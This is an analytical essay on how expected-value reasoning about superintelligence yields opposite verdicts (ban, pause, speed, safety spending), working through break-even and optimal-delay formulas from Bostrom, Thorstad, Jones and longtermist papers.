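# How expected-value reasoning reaches opposite conclusions about catastrophic AI risk

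## The calculation and the decisions it is used for

Expected value is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Someone reasoning by expected value calculates this sum for every available option and picks the option with the highest result. Philosophers, economists and charities have applied the method to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which might cure most diseases and might also kill everyone. Their conclusions range from banning it worldwide to building it as fast as possible. In between, some would delay it for a few years, some would allow it but spend several per cent of national income on safety, and some would rather give their money to other causes. Most of these positions can result from the same short calculation with different numbers.

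*Expected value*, a guide by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a disaster rescue with a 10% chance of saving 100 people, which has an expected value of ten lives. A rescue with a 20% chance of saving 50 people has the same expected value, so someone who goes by expected value alone is indifferent between them, even though the first rescue fails nine times in ten. They also prefer a 50% chance of saving 100 people to saving ten for certain.

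The values in the sum can be lives or dollars, but economists and philosophers use utility, a number for how good an outcome is, because equal amounts of a thing often differ in worth. A donor with $10 billion would do much less good with a second $10 billion than with the first, because good opportunities for giving start to run out. An even chance of doubling that fortune or losing it therefore has an expected gain of zero dollars but an expected loss of utility. Any probability given for an AI catastrophe is somebody's degree of belief, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate.

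80,000 Hours defends the use of expected value by arguing that someone who keeps choosing the option with the highest expected value should end up with the most value over many decisions. This argument is weak for catastrophic AI risk, because extinction leaves no later decisions over which bad luck could even out. Defenders of the method then have to rely on more abstract arguments that any other rule sometimes leads to choices that look irrational, and philosophers still dispute those arguments.

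Much of the writing on the subject comes out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Its members practise cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problem areas by how much good an extra unit of money or work does in each. *Causes and uncertainty*, the first post in a series by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, opens by asking whether a donor should protect children from malaria, reduce suffering on factory farms or try to make AI safer. These efforts help different beings at different times, with very different chances of success. Expected value can compare them all on a single scale, provided someone puts a number on how a chicken's welfare compares with a child's. In practice, few people estimate every number. 80,000 Hours makes little use of explicit estimates in its own work and relies on proxies,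 asking how big, how neglected and how solvable a problem is.

On those tests the charity places the risks of advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems. Part of its case, in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, is that the problem is neglected. It estimates that only about 1,000 people work on getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment) and containing them when they don't (control). The larger part is that the risk is existential. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended could therefore be one, even with billions of people still alive, but a nuclear war that killed 99% of people would not be if the survivors rebuilt. 80,000 Hours observes that a war that killed everyone would be only about 1% worse for the people alive at the time,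 but would also remove all the generations that might have followed.

### The break-even risk

Suppose there are only two options, building superintelligence now or never building it, and that building can end in only two ways. Write S for the value of success, C for the value of catastrophe, B for the value of not building, and p for the probability of catastrophe. The expected value of building is then

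(1 − p) × S + p × C

and the value of not building is simply B. Setting the two equal gives S − p × (S − C) = B, and solving for p gives the break-even risk:

p* = (S − B) / (S − C)

Below p* the calculation favours building, and above it the calculation favours not building. This assumes that success is better than not building and that not building is better than catastrophe, since otherwise there would be no trade-off. The numerator is how much better success is than not building, and the denominator is how much better success is than catastrophe. Adding the same amount to S, B and C, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, leaves p* unchanged, so the choice of zero point and unit does not matter.

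For illustration, let B be 40, representing the years an average person has left, and let C be 0. If success is worth 400, the break-even risk is 360/400, or 90%. If success is worth only 44, because the chooser thinks new wealth and better medicine would improve life by a tenth, the break-even risk is 4/44, or about 9%.

| Success (S) | Not building (B) | Catastrophe (C) | Break-even risk | Value of building at a 20% risk |
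|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 0 | 90% | 320, so build |
| 44 | 40 | 0 | about 9% | 35.2, so do not build |
| 400 | 40 | −400 | 45% | 240, so build |

Two people who agree that the risk is 20% can reach opposite verdicts without either making an arithmetic mistake. Both would lose 40 in a catastrophe, but one stands to gain 360 and the other 4.

The bottom row changes only the value of catastrophe, to −400. Someone who fears lasting mass suffering more than a quick death might choose this value, and it cuts the break-even risk by half. This person still builds at a risk of 20%. At 60%, the two people who value success at 400 disagree, because building is worth 160 to the one who sets catastrophe at 0 and −80 to the other.

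The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same reasoning to years of life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so the break-even probability of human extinction from AI is 97%. Bostrom points out that the tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, could be higher, since such a system might not kill everybody. When people exchange risk estimates, p may be the probability of extinction, of any existential catastrophe or of losing control of AI. These probabilities can differ, and C has to be the value of whichever event p describes.

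A thought experiment from 80,000 Hours challenges the use of expected value to make decisions. It involves a bet with a 51% chance of making the world's future twice as valuable and a 49% chance of destroying the world. In the formula, S = 2, B = 1 and C = 0, which gives a break-even risk of 50%, so the calculation narrowly favours taking the bet. Taking it ten times in a row raises the expected value by about 22% but lowers the chance that the world survives to roughly one in 840. The charity would decline the bet, and thinks most people would, even if they knew the odds were right. Someone can therefore accept every number in the table and still reject expected value as the only basis for a decision, though the charity adds that the known alternatives also have paradoxes.

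### Whether to build, when to build, and how much to spend

The break-even risk is useful only for deciding whether to build now or never. Writers on AI risk often move from that decision to when to build and how much to spend on lowering the risk, without noting that these need separate calculations.

Considering timing adds the option of waiting, and p can now change with the date. If S is still 400, C is still 0 and the risk today is 20%, building now is worth 320. Waiting five years might halve the risk to 10% but lose 20 units of value, because people die in the meantime and the benefits arrive late. Building after the wait would then be worth 0.9 × 380, or 342, so waiting would be better. If the wait reduced the risk only to 18%, building after it would be worth about 312, and building now would be better. The choice depends on how much each year of delay reduces the risk, and the break-even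 risk for building at all, which is 90% throughout, doesn't affect it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superintelligence to be fatal, press this point against people who want to hurry. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call "now or never" a false dichotomy and say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They also argue that B is higher than their opponents assume, because gene therapy and cancer vaccines can advance without superintelligence, narrow medical AI can speed them up, and people who die too early can have their brains preserved in the hope of later revival. Brain preservation is open to doubt, but the medical advances would still raise B. If they raised it from 40 to 80, the break-even risk with S at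 400 would drop from 90% to 80%, and with S at 44 there would be no case for building at any level of risk. Bostrom, by contrast, stresses that 170,000 people die every day and that a world without superintelligence faces other dangers, some of them growing.

A supporter of acceleration can also accept the structure of the timing question. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, the essayist Matthew Barnett (2026) would accept a one-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would cause nearly a billion deaths. Barnett favours speed because of two factual beliefs, that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

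Spending is a different matter again. Here the question is what to pay for a lower p if superintelligence is coming anyway. Each percentage point of risk removed is worth a hundredth of the distance between S and C. With S at 400 and C at 0 that is 4 units, so cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth 40, as much as the entire value of the world without the technology. The person making this calculation would gladly have taken the gamble at 20%, or at 80%. The large prize that makes the gamble acceptable also makes every point of risk expensive. Somebody who puts success at 44 rejects the gamble and yet, if others go ahead regardless, values the same ten-point cut at only 4.4. (This depends on the reason for rejecting it. With success at 400 and catastrophe at −400, the cut is worth 80.)

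Accepting a gamble on AI is therefore consistent with wanting far more money for safety. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has worked on both questions. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, found that on one standard assumption about how people value income, large enough gains could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction, but that if the yearly risk is twice as high, it is better to stop at once. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumed that AI will arrive and concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on safety is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), in a profile for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones treats the two questions as complementary and is no "doomer". Jones thinks a 1% risk is enough to warrant action on an economically large scale.

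### The main verdicts and the inputs behind them

Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on the development of superintelligence. They argue in their book that a system made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction, a claim that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes as the starting point for a draft treaty. With p that close to 100%, the calculation comes out against building even if the break-even risk is 97%. In another supplement, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they write that they would enforce the ban with monitoring and, against a country that continued anyway, with military force. They also suggest that a ban of eighty years might be long enough.

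Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology is ready to deploy, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before full release so that researchers can test the actual system. This is also an answer about timing, and it differs from the ban largely in proposing a delay of months or years rather than decades. Bostrom offered no policy prescription, and the answer depends on counting only the interests of people now alive. Replying to critics under the LessWrong version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he declined to call that stance correct or to endorse it all things considered.

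Effective altruists who rank AI risk as a top cause, including 80,000 Hours, are answering something closer to the spending question, which asks where the next dollar or career does the most good. Their ranking doesn't commit them to a particular launch date. Rethink Priorities doubts that expected value puts existential risk above every other cause as reliably as many effective altruists believe, and takes no position on how donors should divide their money.

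These people can differ over whether to count everyone who might ever live or only those alive today. They can differ over how good the future would be with and without superintelligence, and over whether the bad outcome is the end of everything of value or something better or worse than that. They can also disagree about how quickly the value of extra income or extra years declines, and about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits get less weight. Some give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would, or avoid efforts that will probably achieve nothing. Finally, they can disagree about the probability of catastrophe and the probability that a given delay, law or donation would make it less likely.

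## Counting everyone who might ever live

The largest numbers in the debate over AI come from counting people who do not exist yet. On the impersonal view, the lives of people who might come to exist count as much as those of people who already do.

Most versions of the argument start from a comparison by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater because only the second rules out all later generations, a reason 80,000 Hours also gives.

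Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, puts numbers on the three outcomes. If 10 billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, peace yields 10 billion billion years of human life. The first war kills 99% of people and leaves 80 million survivors. If their descendants take a thousand years to restore the population, a little under 8,000 billion life-years are lost. The second war kills everyone and loses all 10 billion billion. Killing the last 1% therefore does over a million times as much damage as killing the first 99%, although those 80 million people had only a few billion years of life left between them. This conclusion depends on the factual assumption that the survivors would recover and the value judgement that a life which never begins is a loss.

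Pettigrew then imagines a choice between two donations of the same size. One buys mosquito nets and has a 90% chance of saving ten children, each of whom lives another 70 years, and a 10% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 × 70, or 630 life-years. The other lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million billion. If the future contains at least 9 billion billion life-years, the expected value of this donation is about 9,000 life-years, 14 times as much. The second donation will almost certainly achieve nothing, and some people regard the decision rule as faulty for favoring it. The two donations would have equal expected value if humanity could expect 63 million more years instead of a billion. Pettigrew does not endorse the argument. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), the published version of the paper,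 he defends a rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes and can reverse the advice.

### The case for strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger claim that these effects are the most important feature of what people do today. They define the far future as everything beyond about a hundred years from now, and argue that in the most important decisions, the best options are the ones that do the most good after that point.

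An earlier draft, Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), starts from two assumptions: the future is vast in expectation, and consequences matter equally whenever they happen. The second is essential because if wellbeing lost 1% of its weight each year, everything after the first century would make up only about 37% of the total, even in an endless future.

The 2021 paper uses three estimates of how many people will live in the future. The most cautious is 10^14, or 100 trillion, which assumes 10 billion people per century for a million years. Thornley reaches the same figure in *Summary*, a digest of the paper, by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, because people might settle other star systems or create conscious digital minds.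 A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans would alone add 10^32 lives to the expected total. The largest possible population dominates that total unless its probability is correspondingly small.

A vast future gives us reason to act only if we can predictably affect it, and the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill respond by pointing to "persistent states", conditions that tend to last for an extremely long time once the world is in them. Extinction is one, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Permanent control by a superintelligent system, or by a dictator who uses one, could be another. Making the world slightly more likely to end up in a good persistent state therefore affects the far future in a way that does not fade.

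They then compare what $100 achieves in expectation, measured in lives saved or added.

| Use of $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 future people | 10^14 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

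With the cautious estimate, asteroid detection does far less good than mosquito nets and pandemic preparation does about as much, but AI safety still does 4,000 times as much. The AI safety estimate also has the thinnest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and assume that $1 billion of careful spending would avert it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Together, these assumptions imply that each $100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. Greaves and MacAskill call the 0.1% figure highly conservative because the surveys they cite have medians of about 5%, but admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what safety work achieves. They also say that their argument depends crucially on the neglect of these problems, and are unsure whether it would hold if a tenth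 of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) adds that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

### Why the argument favours delay

Counting everyone who might ever live can seem to favor developing technology quickly. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), published more than twenty years before Bostrom's paper counting only people now alive, estimates how many potential lives humanity forgoes by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay forgoes more than 10 trillion lives. If minds could run on computers powered by those stars, the loss is about 10^29 lives a second. On these estimates, developing the necessary technology one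 second sooner would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. Suppose the future holds a billion equally good years. Starting one year late loses a billionth of its value. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one percentage point gains a hundredth of its value, which is as much as 10 million of those years contain. Bostrom puts a percentage point of risk at over 10 million years of delay, and tells utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible, to minimise existential risk before anything else. (The title has since changed its meaning. According to an entry on *Astronomical waste* on an effective altruism forum, writers who use the phrase to support longtermism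 usually mean a future that never arrives, not one that arrives late.)

By this calculation, a one-year delay to superintelligence is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. Barnett would refuse a ten-year delay that cut the probability of extinction by one percentage point, which is a million times the reduction needed to justify a delay of that length. To refuse it consistently, Barnett has to deny that unborn people count equally, or that the future would be so vast, or that a world left to AI would be worthless.

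Someone who accepts all of this should favor delaying AI whenever delay lowers the risk, with almost no limit on how long. They should also oppose a pause if it would raise the total risk by even a tiny amount, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. The diseases that earlier AI might have cured would hardly affect that conclusion.

A calculation in favor of a pause, posted on the forum LessWrong, gives superintelligence a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if people delay it until 2100. It values success in 2034 at $10^26, about the yearly output of a trillion Earths. Success in 2100 is worth 1% less, because in the meantime billions of people die of cancer and old age or suffer in other ways. A future without superintelligence counts as zero. Failure is worth −$10^18, based on the loss of a trillion future lives at $1 million each.

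The expected value is then about 5 × 10^25 for 2034 and 7 × 10^25 for 2100. Waiting would still have the higher expected value if 66 extra years of research raised the chance of success by only a little over half a percentage point. The post's assumption that a 66-year delay loses 1% of the value of the future strengthens the case against waiting, because that loss is far larger than Bostrom's exchange rate implies.

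Some reasonable choices of numbers would change the conclusion, despite the post's claim that none would. Someone who thinks, roughly as Barnett does, that delay would not change the risk gets the opposite answer from the same formula. So does someone who expects a different disaster in the meantime. A 28% chance that nuclear war or a pandemic permanently ended civilisation before 2100 would cancel the advantage of waiting. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts extinction risk from misaligned AI several orders of magnitude above the background risk that AI might help to remove, which is a reason to doubt that the other dangers are so large.

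These numbers support waiting 66 years for a safer machine, but they count heavily against a permanent ban. If the only alternative to building in 2034 were never to build, the break-even risk would be 99.999999%. Someone who took the post's values literally would then risk everything on a one-in-a-million chance of success.

### Whether the future is vast

The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism, grants for the sake of argument that every future life counts and that expected value is the right rule. He objects that many longtermists also believe this century is extremely dangerous, and that a species in constant danger does not have a vast future to lose.

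In *High risk, low reward* he begins with a model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and brings the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 0.1% per century, that is nearly a thousand centuries' worth of value. At 20%, it is four.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting the century itself and everything that might come after. The expected gain is the product of the two, f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth exactly one century. A donor who cut the risk by a trillionth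 would gain a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

The result is awkward for people who think that a high probability of doom makes prevention more valuable. If they measure the cut in percentage points, the same cut is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% per century as when it is 20%. Assuming that the future improves only partly helps their case. With a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century if value grows linearly, and about 60 times the present century if value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, reaches a parallel result about incentives, in which a greater danger of extinction makes societies more impatient and so less willing to pay to prevent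 it. The paper proposes binding international agreements, including on AI safety, and does not suggest that prevention matters less.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the point to published estimates. Many of them assume that averting one catastrophe secures humanity a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average no more than about two in a million per century, but many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the cautious estimate of 100 trillion future people drops to 40 billion. If $100 spent on AI safety still removes a trillionth of the risk, it saves 0.04 lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 for the same amount spent on mosquito nets, so its advantage falls from 4,000-fold to 1.6-fold.

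One of Thorstad's examples concerns spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophes by 1%. The third model in the original paper put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Once Thorstad adds a 20% risk of extinction per century and assumes the spending lowers only this century's biological risk, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. His benchmark for good global health programmes is about $100.

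Thorstad also doubts that there will be so many future people even if humanity survives. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most developed countries, and one projection he cites, which assumes that women everywhere settle at an average of 1.66 children, has only 20 to 30 billion people yet to be born. This is good evidence against assuming that humanity will fill every place it could live in, but weaker evidence about a world with superintelligence, where medicine, the cost of raising children and the kinds of mind that exist might all be different. His estimates leave out digital minds.

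Speculative models of space settlement also depend on such details. In one by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, settlers advance at a tenth of the speed of light, and reducing extinction risk beats global health spending as long as the continuing risk stays below about 1.3% per century. If the settlers spend a thousand years developing each new planet before moving on, as Thorstad assumes, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

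### One dangerous period or a dangerous species

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. According to what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself before learning to handle that power, but will be much safer if it survives the next century or the next few. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea. The philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, relies on a version of it.

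If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, counting this one, the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V

where V is the value of the safe future afterwards. The first term can never exceed one century. The second is the chance that this particular cut makes the difference, multiplied by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by what lies beyond them. The table gives the result in centuries of human life when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century and somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth.

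| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The argument works only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and finds all three inadequate. Humanity might grow wiser, but even uniting the world's large nations under one decision-maker would raise each nation's stake in survival at most about twentyfold, far less than the argument requires. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as one economic model predicts, but that model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the pessimists mainly fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only one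 in 10,000 per century, and a colony on Mars would do little to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad explicitly sets aside a fourth reason, that AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a system able to manage every other risk. This is a large omission in a debate about superintelligence. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply posted on an effective altruism forum, takes up this possibility and distinguishes risks that recur from risks that people run once. Nuclear war can happen in any year that nuclear weapons exist. The arrival of superintelligence may be a single transition, and if people survive it, or if such a machine turns out to be impossible, much of the danger is over. The reply gives a 5 or 10% chance that something, perhaps a benign superintelligence, will permanently secure humanity's survival.

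Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 200 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second, so on average it is worth about ten. That is a hundred times what Thorstad's simple model gives, and it does not rely on a tiny probability. His formal result is correct, but it depends on near-certainty that the danger will continue, which nobody has good grounds for. The 5% is one writer's judgement, though, and a figure of 0.05% would bring the average back near Thorstad's answer.

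Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert, in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that he does not think existential risk is very high and that, after his corrections, preventing malaria might do more good. His view of the risk is consistent with the model, which describes only what follows for people who believe the risk is high.

How long the danger lasts also affects how much delay is worth accepting. With a continuing risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect roughly 500 more years. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth about five years of delay rather than 10 million, if the years spent waiting are worth little compared with the years afterwards. The trade Barnett refuses, ten years of delay for a one-point reduction, would therefore be a bad one even for somebody who counts every future life.

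The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* raises a further objection, starting from a calculation in which a dollar saves about 3 × 10^39 lives. The calculation multiplies a small cut in near-term risk by the average value of the whole future, which assumes that every averted extinction leads to an average future. The post suggests that probability moves mostly to worlds slightly better than the ones in which humans die out soon. In the extreme case, the last person dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

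How much of the future people gain by averting a disaster depends on how they avert it. Engineers who switch off a dangerous AI system gain only a year if a rival company builds the same thing a year later, but they may gain the long future if they find a method that keeps every later system under control. A pause on AI therefore has the enormous value in Bostrom's argument only if people use the time to make the eventual system safer or to build institutions that can stop unsafe ones indefinitely.

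These are all disputes about facts or forecasts: how long humanity would otherwise last, how many people there would be, whether the danger from AI comes once or keeps returning, and whether delay reduces that danger or only postpones it. So is whether AI is dangerous at all. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about the arguments for that risk also weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty, global health and climate change look more attractive by comparison.

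Such doubts affect spending much more than timing. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 10%, a dollar of safety work that removes a fixed fraction of the risk does a hundredth as much good, and a dollar spent on mosquito nets may do more. A ten-year delay that removed one hundredth of that 0.1% would still have an expected gain a thousand times larger than the loss from waiting, provided that a billion years lay ahead and every life in them counted. Whether all those lives should count is a question about values that forecasting can't settle.

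## Counting only the people alive today

People who hold the person-affecting view leave those future lives out of the calculation. They judge an outcome only by its effect on particular people, in this case the people alive now. They still regard extinction as terrible, because it would take the remaining years of life from 8 billion people, but they don't count the absence of future generations as a further loss. They weigh the risk of extinction against the chance that AI will arrive in time to save people who would otherwise die of cancer, heart disease or old age.

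Bostrom does this weighing at length in his 2026 paper. He starts with one line of arithmetic and adds complications one at a time. He leaves out digital minds with moral status, the possibility that we live in a simulation, and other matters he calls "arcane".

### Surgery and Russian roulette

Opponents of building superintelligence sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because people will keep dying of other causes if superintelligence isn't built. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death but, if it works, gives the patient many years in better health. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. Bostrom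 answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that the old and the gravely ill will die soon.

The 40 years behind his break-even risk of 97% are roughly the gap between world life expectancy, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine could hold everyone at that rate permanently, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

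Life might also become better as well as longer. Write q0 and q1 for the quality of a year of life before and after success, and m0 and m1 for the yearly death rates. The break-even risk is then

p* = 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

| Quality of life after success | Break-even risk if success gives 1,400 years | Break-even risk if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
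| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

The last column describes a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to the 40 years people can already expect, perhaps because ageing is too hard to reverse. Somebody who expects this, and no great improvement in daily life, should refuse a 40% risk. The very high figures depend on a forecast about medicine, or on a belief that life after success would be many times better than life now. Bostrom told critics that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He added that it would be highly misleading to read the model as calling a 97% risk "acceptable".

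### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, Bostrom assumes a constant yearly death rate of m0 = 1/40 before launch and m1 = 1/1400 after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0, and safety research lowers it at a continuous rate r. (If it falls by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.) A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1

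The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p0 e^(−rt) = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The left side is the risk on launch day. The right side is a threshold, and the best plan is to wait until the risk has fallen to it. Solving for t gives the best delay:

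t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the starting risk is already below the threshold, the formula gives a negative number and the best plan is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting adds deaths equal to only a little over 1% of people and is worthwhile. If the risk is 5%, waiting a year lowers it by half a point but adds deaths equal to more than 2% of people, so waiting is not worthwhile.

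| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | now | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
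| 90% | 1.0% | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who reran the model found the misprint, and the formula bears the reader out.)

The long delays occur when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still useful, since very slow research makes waiting pointless and very fast research reduces the risk quickly. With progress of 10% a year, the optimal plan for any starting risk above 19% is to wait until the risk falls to 19% and then launch (see the threshold column). That plan still has nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody.

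The constant death rate of 1/40 a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The rate of 1/40 is right on average over a lifetime, but many people alive today are young and will die decades from now. The lower rate is therefore the relevant one for a delay of a few years. It reduces the launch threshold from 19% to about 6% when research removes 10% of the risk a year. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is then about ten years, allowing for the gradual ageing of today's population, compared with eight months in the original model. With a starting risk of 5%, it would still be best to launch at once.

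### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

Bostrom then adds a discount rate, ρ, which makes a life with a yearly death rate of m worth 1/(m + ρ) years. A discount rate of 3% reduces the 1,400 years to 33 and the 40 years to 18. The break-even risk for building now or never falls from 97% to 44%. None of the improvements in quality changed it nearly as much.

In the formula for the best delay, discounting replaces m0 + r in the numerator with m0 + ρ + r, which always lengthens the wait if life after success is no better than life now. When the starting risk is 50% and research removes only 1% of it a year, discounting changes the best plan from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If research removes only 0.1% a year, the wait is 142 years. Under Bostrom's constant death rate, about 3% of today's people would still be alive by then, but in reality they would all be dead, so for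 them waiting that long is the same as never launching.

The prospect of a better life after success shortens the best delay, because each year of waiting is a year of worse living. It can also reverse the effect of discounting. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years when quality of life stays the same, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years when life after success is twice as good, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

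At a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good life after success would not justify launching immediately if the initial risk of catastrophe were 50%. The best plan would be to wait about three and a half years, because a better life after success also means a greater loss if the launch fails.

In the models so far, a 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year life, but most people would probably put the ratio lower. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip between dying now and doubling their remaining lifespan. He accounts for this by assuming diminishing marginal utility in years of life, with the utility function x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where x is the number of years after adjusting for quality and discounting. Studies in health economics suggest a γ of roughly 0.15 to 0.35, and he uses 0.26 as the middle case.

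The table shows the best delay as each change is added to those above it, assuming research removes 10% of the risk a year.

| Model | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good after success | now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With diminishing utility (γ = 0.26) | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

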